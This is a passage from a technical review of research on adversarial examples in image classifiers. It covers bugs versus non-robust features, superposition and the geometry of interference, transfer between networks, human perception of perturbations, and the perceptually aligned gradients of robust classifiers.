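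Later work tends to assume the general character of non-robust features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes them as weak, high-frequency directions and, following earlier work, makes them more numerous than robust ones in its artificial data. It calls this setup an approximation, and its setting differs from image classification. Goh's sum of many fine-grained directions fits the same description, but he built it to satisfy the definition of a non-robust feature and did not recover it from a deep network. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, also writing in Distill, showed that networks can learn to classify images from their high-frequency part alone. This proves that high frequencies contain information useful for classification, but not that adversarial perturbations consist of it.

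Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a classifier relies on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier. They add that methods that force explanations to look sensible will hide part of what the classifier uses. This argument assumes that people cannot learn to interpret these features. Their experiments did not test that assumption, because they never asked people to say what a perturbation contained.

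## Perturbations that exploit one network's weights or internal geometry

The mislabelled-image experiment showed that ordinary adversarial perturbations carry information about the target class, but not that a perturbation needs this information to work. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one classifier almost every time but hardly ever fool another classifier trained the same way. A new network trained on the perturbed images learns nothing that helps it classify ordinary pictures. These perturbations exploit accidental properties of one training run, so studying them would not show what the classifier had learned about cats.

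Later researchers have tried to measure how many ordinary perturbations are accidents of this kind. Others have looked for the cause of adversarial perturbations in the way a network packs many features into few activations.

### Perturbations that fool a single network

An ordinary attack tends to pick up features of the target class along the way. In Nakkiran's example, a search that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To prevent this, he trained ten more networks on CIFAR-10. They had the same design as the attacked network (ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network) but different random starting weights. His search then minimised

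$$L(f, x, y_{\text{targ}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y),$$

where $f$ is the attacked network, $f_i$ are the ten others, $y$ is the true class and $y_{\text{targ}}$ the target. The first term pulls $f$ towards the target, and the second keeps the other ten on the true class. Making the dog bluer would lower the first term but raise the second, since the other networks also associate blue with planes. The search therefore favours changes that affect $f$ alone.

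Nakkiran tested the result on a freshly trained ResNet18 that he had not used in the search. He also repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which every image has the label of the next class on the list. The last two columns give the accuracy of the network trained on those images, measured on ordinary images, first against their true labels and then against the shifted labels.

| Limit and attack | Fools attacked network | Fools new network | True labels | Shifted labels |
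|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per value, ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| 8/255 per value, Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Length 2.5, ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Length 2.5, Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With his perturbations, the new network learned from the visible content and so gave cats the wrong label it had been trained on. But this does not prove that the perturbations contain no features of the data. The second term rewards any change that makes the ten other networks more confident in the true class, so the search may have added faint features of that class. In the mislabelled set, those features would agree with the visible content and strengthen its link to the wrong label.

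Nakkiran also built a problem in which fragility cannot come from non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10 percent are mislabeled. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel value. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 of these images was also robust after a single pass through the data. Once it had fitted 99.9 percent of the labels, it failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. He argues that a network can fit the wrong labels only by making its output change very steeply between nearby images.

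In their reply to Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues point out that the perturbations that did not transfer to other networks also did not help a newly trained network classify ordinary images. They think this strengthens the link between transfer and features of the data.

### Sorting perturbations with an ensemble

If that link is reliable, transfer can serve as a test for individual perturbations. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turn it into a measurement. They use the name "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that succeed without adding or removing features of the data. To find them, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and average the class probabilities that the copies produce. Writing $\tilde f$ for this average, they compute

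$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho_{y_{\text{src}},\,y_{\text{adv}}}}.$$

The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the ensemble's output for the original image and its output for the perturbed one. This distance is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The denominator is the average of the same distance over pairs of unaltered images, one from the original class and one from the target class. A value near 1 means that the perturbation changed the ensemble's output as much as replacing a real image of a cat with one of a dog would, while a value near 0 means that the output barely changed.

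Suppose there are only two classes, and the ensemble gives every ordinary cat a 95 percent probability of being a cat and every ordinary dog a 95 percent probability of being a dog. A perturbation that lowers a cat's probability of being a cat from 95 to 90 percent then has a $JS_\Delta$ of about 0.10.

The measure depends on the assumption that independently trained copies share the features they take from the data and differ in their quirks. In the first of two tests that support this assumption, Crawford and colleagues repeated Nakkiran's experiment. A network trained on ordinary fixed-target perturbations reached 33.4 percent accuracy on true labels, and one trained on non-transferring perturbations reached 7.8 percent.

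In the second test, they applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training to the perturbed pictures. A perturbation that changes real features should survive these edits, just as a cat is still a cat after a slight rotation. Ordinary perturbations kept the target label 95.1 percent of the time, but those made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9 percent of the time. In 85.7 percent of cases with Nakkiran's method, the attacked network returned to the correct label.

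The contrast is striking, but the test's design exaggerates it. The test allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, so ordinary ones could be far stronger than they need to be to fool a standard classifier. Nakkiran's method also pushes the picture towards its true class, and that push may survive a rotation that disables the fragile part of the perturbation. Still, an edit that stops working when the picture moves slightly cannot show that the classifier relies on a stable property of images.

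### The smallest perturbations are the least informative

Crawford and colleagues then applied the measure to ordinary attacks on a standard ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. Each column shows results for one limit on how much each pixel value can change. The last three rows give the share of successful attacks with a $JS_\Delta$ below each threshold.

| | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
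| Accuracy under attack | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Below 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Below 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

At the tightest limit, nearly two thirds of the successful perturbations hardly affected the copies, compared with almost none at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a feature of the data, and that attacks alter features once the limit allows. A robust classifier showed the same pattern at larger limits, with 36.6 percent of successful perturbations below 0.10 at 8/255 and 3.5 percent at 32/255.

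When size is measured by change in pixel values, the smallest edits that change a classifier's prediction are the ones most likely to depend on a single network. This complicates the use of counterfactuals to explain a classifier, because a counterfactual is usually defined as the smallest edit that changes the prediction.

However, a low score does not always indicate a bug. A slight change in a real feature can flip the answer for a picture that lies close to the boundary between two classes. The copies may respond to the same feature, but so weakly that $JS_\Delta$ stays near zero. Successful attacks at 1/255 probably include many such pictures, because most pictures withstand an attack of that size.

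Crawford and colleagues have some evidence that a separate weakness also exists. They trained networks with sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little. At 1/255, the share of successful perturbations scoring below 0.01 fell from 23.1 to 0.5 percent. But altering features of the data still took an average change of about 0.013 per pixel value, or three brightness steps, against 0.051 for a robust classifier. The training thus removed many of the perturbations that affected only one network without making the network's features more robust.

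They also used the measure on networks trained on robustified images, which Ilyas and colleagues had filtered through a robust classifier. Standard training on these images gave 42.2 percent accuracy under attack at 3/255 but only 2.0 percent at 8/255, where a robust classifier reached 61.6 percent. If the filter had removed all non-robust features, bugs would have to account for this difference, but only 9.6 percent of the successful perturbations at 8/255 scored below 0.10, so most also changed the predictions of other networks trained on the robustified images.

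Crawford and colleagues also repeated the filtering procedure with the newly trained network in place of the robust classifier. The resulting images looked like the random images used as starting points, as they do when the procedure uses a standard classifier. They infer that robustified images still contain non-robust features and that standard training finds them again. In their view, the features a network uses depend on how it processes images as well as on the dataset. This offers an explanation for the limited robustness that Li and colleagues had measured in networks trained on robustified images, and it weakens the original idea that the filter cleanly separates robust from non-robust features.

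### Storing more features than there are dimensions

The ensemble measure shows whether other networks respond to a perturbation, but not what happens inside them. One proposed mechanism is based on the limited number of activations in a layer. If each feature corresponds to a direction, a layer with two activations has room for only two directions at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have activations by letting the directions overlap, which they call superposition.

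"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then restore them. When all five features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

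Overlap has a cost. If feature $i$ is present with strength $a_i$ and has the direction $v_i$, of length 1, the layer holds the sum $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Measuring feature $j$ along its own direction gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The second term is called interference. On ordinary inputs it stays small because few features are present at once, and the network can learn to cut off small values. But an attacker can slightly activate many features in a combination that ordinary data never produce, so that their interference adds up.

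Superposition is hard to avoid in image classifiers. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 activations, so the directions it uses to score the classes cannot all be at right angles to one another.

### Five classes in a plane

Stevinson and colleagues study the effect in an artificial task. Each input $x$ lists the amount of evidence for each class, and the true class is by definition the one with the most evidence. A linear network compresses $x$ into a shorter vector, $h = W_e x$, and computes the class scores as $z = W_d h$. Let $v_i$ be column $i$ of $W_e$, the direction in which evidence for class $i$ changes $h$, and let $w_c$ be row $c$ of $W_d$, the direction the network uses to score class $c$.

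Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score of class $t$ relative to class $s$. Adding $\delta$ to the input changes the difference between the two scores by

$$(w_t - w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta.$$

For a $\delta$ of fixed length, this product is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as the vector that multiplies it. The best perturbation is therefore

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta_i \propto v_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$$

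for each input. How much the attack changes the evidence for class $i$ depends on how far that class's direction overlaps with the line from $s$ to $t$, whether or not class $i$ has anything to do with the decision.

A network can store five classes in two numbers by giving each class a direction of length 1, with the directions spaced 72 degrees apart. If the network also measures each class along that class's direction, then to move the answer from class 0 to class 1, the change to input $i$ should be proportional to $\cos(72^\circ(i-1)) - \cos(72^\circ i)$. The last two columns show this change, multiplied by 0.05, applied to one example.

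| Class | Direction | Relative change | Evidence before | Evidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | −0.69 | 0.600 | 0.565 |
| 1 | 72° | 0.69 | 0.400 | 0.435 |
| 2 | 144° | 1.12 | 0.100 | 0.156 |
| 3 | 216° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 288° | −1.12 | 0.100 | 0.044 |

Before the attack, class 0 scores 0.67 and class 1 scores 0.54. Afterwards, class 0 scores 0.59 and class 1 scores 0.62, so the network outputs class 1, although class 0 still has the most evidence. The attack changes the evidence for classes 2 and 4 the most, and those changes account for nearly three quarters of the shift between the two scores. An attack of the same length that changed only the evidence for classes 0 and 1 would have failed.

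The edit correctly shows that this network's choice between classes 0 and 1 depends on the evidence for class 2. Changing that evidence alone changes the scores for classes 0 and 1, so the network relies on it in the causal sense. But this dependence is a side effect of fitting five classes into a plane. Under the task's rules, evidence for class 2 is no reason to prefer class 1 to class 0. Someone who read the edit as a list of what makes the network choose class 1 would describe the network's behaviour correctly but misunderstand the task.

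If the network had five numbers, it could place all five directions at right angles. The best attack would then only lower the evidence for class 0 and raise the evidence for class 1 by the same amount. The answer would change only when there really was more evidence for class 1 than for class 0. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with one dimension per class and found no successful adversarial example in 1,000 attempts.

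### Attacks on trained networks

In trained networks, Stevinson and colleagues compared the predicted perturbation with the one that projected gradient descent found. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and averages about 0 for random ones, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for thirty classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for ninety classes in thirty dimensions. A close match is almost guaranteed in a linear network, because the gradient that the search follows is built from differences between the $w_c$, mapped back through $W_e$. Attacks that do not use the network's exact gradient are a better check, and they matched the prediction less closely. With ninety classes, a method that estimates the gradient by trial changes reached 0.79, and a random search guided by the scores reached 0.55.

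Varying the ratio of classes to dimensions, which sets how tightly the network must pack its classes, gives better evidence that superposition causes the weakness. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 percent for two classes to 75.8 for four, 31.0 for six and 11.1 for eight. With five dimensions and the same ratios, it fell from 92.0 to 33.5 percent.

The geometry also determines whether an attack transfers to another network. Suppose a second network stores the same five classes in a pentagon, but in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2 around the circle. The perturbation in the table does not change the difference between the second network's scores for classes 0 and 1, because the gain from classes 0 and 1 cancels the loss from classes 2 and 4. If the second network's pentagon were instead a rotated or mirrored copy of the first, all the overlaps would be the same and the attack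 would work equally well.

The arrangement a network learns depends partly on its data. When Stevinson and colleagues generated evidence for each class independently, networks with different starting weights learned different arrangements, and 5 percent of attacks transferred. When the classes came in pairs that tended to occur together, transfer rose to 33 percent. When all the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98 percent of attacks transferred.

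They then tested photographs with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. They trained these networks on four collections, including CIFAR-10, and forced the last layer through a bottleneck of $m$ numbers. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed the score of every class and compared these pushes with the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes, which would have matched in any case. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with $m = 2$ and 0.16 with $m = 10$, where there is one dimension per class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as $m$ rose from 20 to 100. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

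Part of the correlation at $m = 2$ follows from the design, since all ten scores then depend on two numbers. But the same pattern appeared without a bottleneck. Weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small, also reduces the number of dimensions a network uses. As stronger weight decay cut that number from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Another of their results limits what superposition can explain. Under a small attack of 2/255, the CIFAR-10 transformers kept 11.5 percent accuracy with the tightest bottleneck and 13.8 percent with the widest. Giving every class its own dimension at the end of the network therefore did almost nothing to protect it, and something else, perhaps superposition in earlier layers, must have left the wide networks open to attack. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the weakness is not just a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred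 and noisy pictures improved a great deal as the bottleneck widened. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) consider superposition a possible primary cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, increasing superposition mostly made the networks easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where features sat in opposite pairs. Robust training reduced superposition.

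Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized classifier, so in ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions chosen from a large learned set. This should be harder when a layer packs more features together. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of robust classifiers more accurately than those of standard ones. They also counted active features in 100,000 images. In the last group of layers, the average rose from 126 on ordinary images to 351 on images attacked with projected gradient descent, but a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

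These results fit the idea that strong attacks work by activating many interfering features, but they also fit the account of Ilyas and colleagues. If robust training stops a network from using non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store, so superposition falls. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their measure of superposition in ResNet18 is indirect and that they cannot say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

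### What transfer proves

Crawford and colleagues treat a perturbation that also affects other networks as one that changed features of the data. That inference can be wrong in the pentagon. The perturbation there mostly alters evidence for classes 2 and 4, yet it would fool any copy with the same arrangement, because the shared geometry would cause the same error in each. The ensemble measure would therefore count it as a change to data features.

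Both explanations are consistent with the mathematics of transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers a network that computes $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the image. A second network can use the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^\top w$, for any invertible matrix $Q$. The two matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every image and every attack on the pixels transfers perfectly, even though their internal geometry may be quite different. But if $Q$ is a random rotation in 512 dimensions, an attack designed for the first network's representation and applied directly to the second's has on average about 4 percent of its original effect, and it is as likely to help as to harm.

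Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in ten ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10, where attacks on the pixels transferred between networks but attacks on inner layers mostly did not. When a pixel perturbation transfers, it therefore shows that two networks respond alike to it, but not whether this is because they learned the same feature or because they overlap their features in the same way.

The two explanations are easier to reconcile if the shared geometry reflects correlations in the data. In experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, networks arrived at the same arrangement only when such correlations favoured it. Their image classifiers also placed similar classes, such as cats and dogs, close together across runs. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that store which words occur in pieces of internet text. It argues that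 the usual view of interference as mere noise is incomplete for realistic data, because related features form clusters. If two features often occur together, letting one slightly activate the other can be a reasonable guess that both are present. A perturbation that exploits this overlap then relies on a real regularity in the data, even though it combines features in a way no real picture would.

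Both accounts can hold for the same perturbation if "data feature" means any statistical pattern the network learned from its training pictures. They conflict if it means what Ilyas and colleagues intended, a property that predicts the target class. The difference matters for explaining a prediction, because a faint trace of fur would be a reason to answer "cat", but a change in the "ship" score that happens to make "car" more likely would not be a reason to answer "car".

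Training a new network on the perturbations does not fully separate these cases either. In the pentagon, an attack towards class 1 can start from any of the other four classes. The relative changes, averaged over those four, are 1.25 for class 1, 0.39 for classes 0 and 2, and −1.01 for classes 3 and 4. The side effects partly cancel, and the largest change is an increase in real evidence for class 1. A new network trained on perturbations with random target classes could learn a correct rule from that increase, even though much of each perturbation's effect comes from interference. Gorton and Lewis suggest a similar explanation for the original experiment.

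Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer that others had trained on 14 million images. It classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and its class directions ended up evenly spaced but in a different order each time it was fine-tuned, like the two pentagons. If ordinary attacks still transferred between such networks, a shared arrangement of the classes could not be the cause. They measured transfer only in their artificial task, so this comparison remains to be made.

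*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks transferred better among robust classifiers than among standard ones, even across architectures, and attributed this to robust training making the classifiers sensitive to the same regions of the input. If transfer were a sign of non-robust features in particular, we would expect less of it among networks trained to avoid them. Transfer seems to increase with how similarly two networks respond to images, whatever kind of feature is involved.

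A failure to transfer is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a network can have a dependence that other networks don't share. The first pentagon network depends on the evidence for class 2 when it chooses between classes 0 and 1. Since this network is linear, the perturbation in the table has the same effect on its scores for classes 0 and 1 whatever the input. Yet the perturbation has no effect on the choice between those classes in a network with a different arrangement.

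## Whether people can see what a perturbation changes

A perturbation can explain a classifier's answer to a person only if that person can see what it changed. The experiments described so far don't test this, because they used other networks to find out what a perturbation contains. Ilyas and colleagues argued that non-robust features cannot give people a meaningful explanation, but they didn't test this claim on people. In later experiments, people shown images perturbed to fool standard classifiers guessed the classifier's answer somewhat more often than chance, but they could do this without knowing why it gave that answer. Perturbations made for robust classifiers often look like parts of the target class, so people can interpret them much more easily. However, robust classifiers have learned to use different features from standard ones.

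### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to "think like a machine". They told participants that a machine names the object in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers, then had them guess which label it had chosen for pictures that had produced such answers. The first of eight experiments used 48 "fooling" images, abstract patterns that an evolutionary search had adjusted until AlexNet, an early deep network, classified them as familiar objects. Participants chose between the machine's label and a random one from the other images, and they picked the machine's label 74 percent of the time.

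Other experiments used handwritten digits with some pixels altered, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with misleading surface textures. For most of these, Zhou and Firestone reported the percentage of participants who did better than chance, usually between 80 and 90. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the machine.

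| Pictures | Choice | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | Eight pictures for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Nine digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner | Machine's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
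| Objects with misleading textures | Machine's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

The two ways of counting can give very different impressions. With 48 labels to choose from, a participant who matched the machine on two of the 48 images counted as better than chance, and so did half of those who matched it on one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45 percent of blindfolded participants would pass this test. About 90 percent actually passed, so people did see something. But none of the 335 participants in the two versions of this task agreed with the machine on half of the images or more.

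None of these pictures contains an adversarial perturbation in the strict sense, because the patterns and alterations are all visible. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could decode subtler perturbations, such as the tiny changes to every pixel that make a network label a well-known photograph of a panda "gibbon". They suggest that eyesight may be the obstacle, since many such changes are too small to alter what a screen displays. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the main reason people and networks differ. People also disagree with networks about images whose patterns they can see clearly, and some attacks only change an object's colour or pose.

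### Ruling out the wrong labels

People can beat chance in a multiple-choice task without recognising what the network recognised. One fooling image, which the network labels "volcano", contains a bright orange curve. If the other labels have nothing to do with orange curves, a participant can reach the right answer by ruling them out. Dujmović and colleagues therefore used "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, since pictures of all three can contain an orange curve.

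They did the same for ten images, with four labels each. Agreement was 49.8 percent when the alternatives were random and 28.5 percent when they shared visible features with the image, against a chance level of 25 percent. Elimination would produce roughly these results, since a participant who rules out two of the four labels and then guesses will be right half the time, and one who can't rule out any will be right a quarter of the time. The network, by contrast, gave its own label a probability above 99 percent with all 999 alternatives available.

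How often people agreed with the network also depended on which fooling image represented each class. When Dujmović and colleagues used the images that earlier participants had rated least like each class, agreement fell below chance, although the network was just as confident about them. People agreed with the network no more often than chance on new static-like images that the team generated with a standard attack.

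Choosing images that fooled many networks did not help either. In another experiment, each of 20 images fooled at least nine of ten networks, but participants scored below chance when the alternatives shared visible features with the image. At least for fooling images, then, transfer between networks is a poor guide to whether people will understand an image.

Even a high score would not show that people can read these images as explanations. Anyone who runs the classifier already knows that its output was "volcano". They need to learn from the image which property led to that output, and the experiments did not ask participants to identify it. Someone who picks "volcano" because of the orange curve has noticed one visible property, but may have missed whatever led the network to classify the image as a volcano rather than a lighter.

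### Changes of a few brightness steps

Subtle perturbations affect people, but only slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) imitated the first stages of human vision when computing their perturbations. Perturbations that transferred strongly between networks also influenced people who saw each picture briefly. According to Dujmović and colleagues, the pictures appeared for around 70 milliseconds and people's accuracy fell by less than 10 percent.

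Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, began with a similar test. They let each pixel value change by up to 32 brightness steps, flashed the pictures at 38 participants, and asked them to choose between the true class and the target class. As a control, they flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its strength but destroys its fit with the picture. The upright perturbations raised the error rate by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the control, but some of this effect may have occurred because the perturbation hid useful details. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still made more errors with the upright perturbations (13.5 against 8.9 percent).

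The later experiments used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps, and set no time limit. In one, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the version that looked more like a truck. Because both questions used the same pair, a general preference for the sharper or less distorted version could not explain the answers.

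The 389 participants' choices matched the networks' predictions about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, averaged over the four perturbation sizes. With changes of only 2 steps, they matched 52 percent of the time. A network not used to make the perturbations chose the predicted version 85.3 percent of the time. People also made few errors when classifying a single perturbed picture, even with changes of 16 steps.

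An accuracy of 52 percent is good evidence that people respond to something in the perturbation, but it would be little help to someone trying to interpret one. If each judgement were independent and had a 52 percent chance of being right, identifying the cat version with 95 percent confidence would take a majority vote of about 1,700 judgements. Even then, the vote would only identify a class the experimenter had already named.

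The result does count against the idea that these perturbations consist only of patterns people cannot perceive. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. They also compared perturbations from a convolutional network with those from a network based on self-attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate distant parts of an image. At 16 steps, people more often judged the self-attention version closer to the target class. Those perturbations contained more edges, and people's choices correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edge strength.

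### Perturbations that look like the target class

Edges are much more prominent in perturbations of robust classifiers than in those of standard ones. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradient of the loss as an image. The images looked like noise for standard classifiers, but for robust classifiers they followed the edges and other recognisable parts of the object, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping the values.

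Tsipras and colleagues then ran projected gradient descent with a much larger limit on perturbation size than the one used in training. The perturbed images from robust classifiers often looked like members of another class, and blending them gradually with the originals gave a plausible transition between the two. Under the same limit, the perturbed images from standard classifiers looked like noisy versions of the originals. The size of the change therefore can't explain why the robust classifiers' perturbations were readable.

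Tsipras and colleagues explain the difference by what a classifier has learned to ignore. Robust training teaches it to keep its answer when the pixels change in ways people hardly notice, so an attack has to change something people do notice. The researchers judged the results by eye and called this part of their work exploratory. The explanation is also incomplete, because many large changes to an image are visible but don't look like part of any object. A classifier could ignore faint noise and still respond to strong noise.

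### Staying close to real images

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation for why the visible change tends to look like something real. As in the dimpled manifold model, they treat real images as lying on a surface, the data manifold. Moving along the surface turns a real image into a slightly different real image, perhaps by changing the shape of an ear, while moving off it adds something real images don't contain, such as static.

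At each image, the gradient of a class score $f$ splits into a part along the surface, $\nabla^{\text{on}} f$, and a part perpendicular to it, $\nabla^{\text{off}} f$. If the surface had 1,000 dimensions and the image had 150,528 pixel values, a gradient in a random direction would have less than 1 percent of its squared length along the surface and would look like noise to a person.

To measure how sensitive a classifier is to each kind of change, Srinivas and colleagues add random noise $u$ to the image. They compare its effect on the score with the effect of $u_{\text{off}}$, the part of the noise that points off the surface. As the noise shrinks,

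$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

This follows because a small change $u$ shifts the score by about $\nabla f(x)\cdot u$. The left ratio is low when the classifier mostly ignores off-surface noise, and the right ratio is low when its gradient lies mostly along the surface, so for small changes these are the same property. A classifier that ignores such noise but still responds to the shape of an ear must have a gradient that looks like a change to an ear.

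Robust training does not tell the classifier which changes lie off the surface, so it's not obvious why it should produce this property. Srinivas and colleagues argue from a simple form of robust training that adds a penalty $\lambda\|\nabla f\|^2$ to the usual loss. The penalty splits into two parts:

$$\lambda\|\nabla f\|^2 = \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f\|^2.$$

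Reducing sensitivity along the surface makes real images harder to tell apart, which raises the ordinary loss. Reducing sensitivity off the surface does not raise that loss on the training images, because they all lie on the surface. Training should therefore remove the off-surface sensitivity first.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 followed this order. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them, and trained ResNet18 classifiers to be increasingly robust. The standard classifiers were more sensitive to random changes off the surface than along it. Moderate robust training reduced sensitivity off the surface but left sensitivity along it about the same. Too much robust training also reduced sensitivity along the surface, and accuracy dropped steeply.

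Srinivas and colleagues also compared the classifiers' gradients with those of a diffusion model, which indicate how to change a noisy image to make it more like a real one. The similarity peaked at an intermediate level of robustness, so a very robust classifier's gradients can be less readable than those of a moderately robust one. The researchers measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in AlexNet. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity fairly well, but no participants looked at these gradients.

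Looking realistic is still not enough, because changing the background can also turn one real image into another. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier, one that knows the exact probability of each class, is zero on any part of the image that is independent of the class. In a test with handwritten digits, they added a letter "A" that carried no information about the digit. A standard classifier was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and a robust one much more so. If the background predicts the class, even an ideal classifier may use it, so its gradient can highlight the background. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that robust training makes deep networks insensitive to off-surface changes.

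### Counterfactuals drawn from robust classifiers

If the gradient of a robust classifier looks like part of an object, a search can produce a counterfactual edit by changing the pixels directly, without a generative model. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* with sparse edits, where most of the change falls on relatively few pixels.

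The way a search measures the size of a change determines how sparse the result is. Suppose the search limits $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel value $i$ and $p$ is greater than 1. If the gradient at that pixel value is $g_i$, the change that raises the score most satisfies

$$|\delta_i| \propto |g_i|^{1/(p-1)}.$$

When $p$ is very large, every value changes by nearly the same amount, as in attacks that limit each pixel separately. With $p = 2$, a value whose gradient is ten times larger changes ten times as much, and with $p = 1.5$ it changes a hundred times as much. Lowering $p$ therefore concentrates the edit where the classifier is most sensitive. This helps people see what the edit changes only if the gradient is already readable. With a standard classifier, lowering $p$ would mostly reduce the number of noisy pixels.

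Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Strong and precise modulation of human percepts via robustified ANNs*, used perturbations generated with robust networks to change people's responses to pictures. This is better evidence of readability than the impressions of the researchers who made the images. But Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, point out that such effects need only a partial match between people and networks.

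Something similar happens in models of the brain. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used image classifiers and other vision networks to predict activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies or scenes. Tiny perturbations greatly changed the predictions of models built on standard networks, but often had little effect on other models that predicted brain activity equally well. Perturbations from robust networks transferred better to other models and changed the images in meaningful ways. These results concern predicted activity, and McNeal and Ratan Murty present them as predictions for future experiments to test.

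### Small parts of visible patterns

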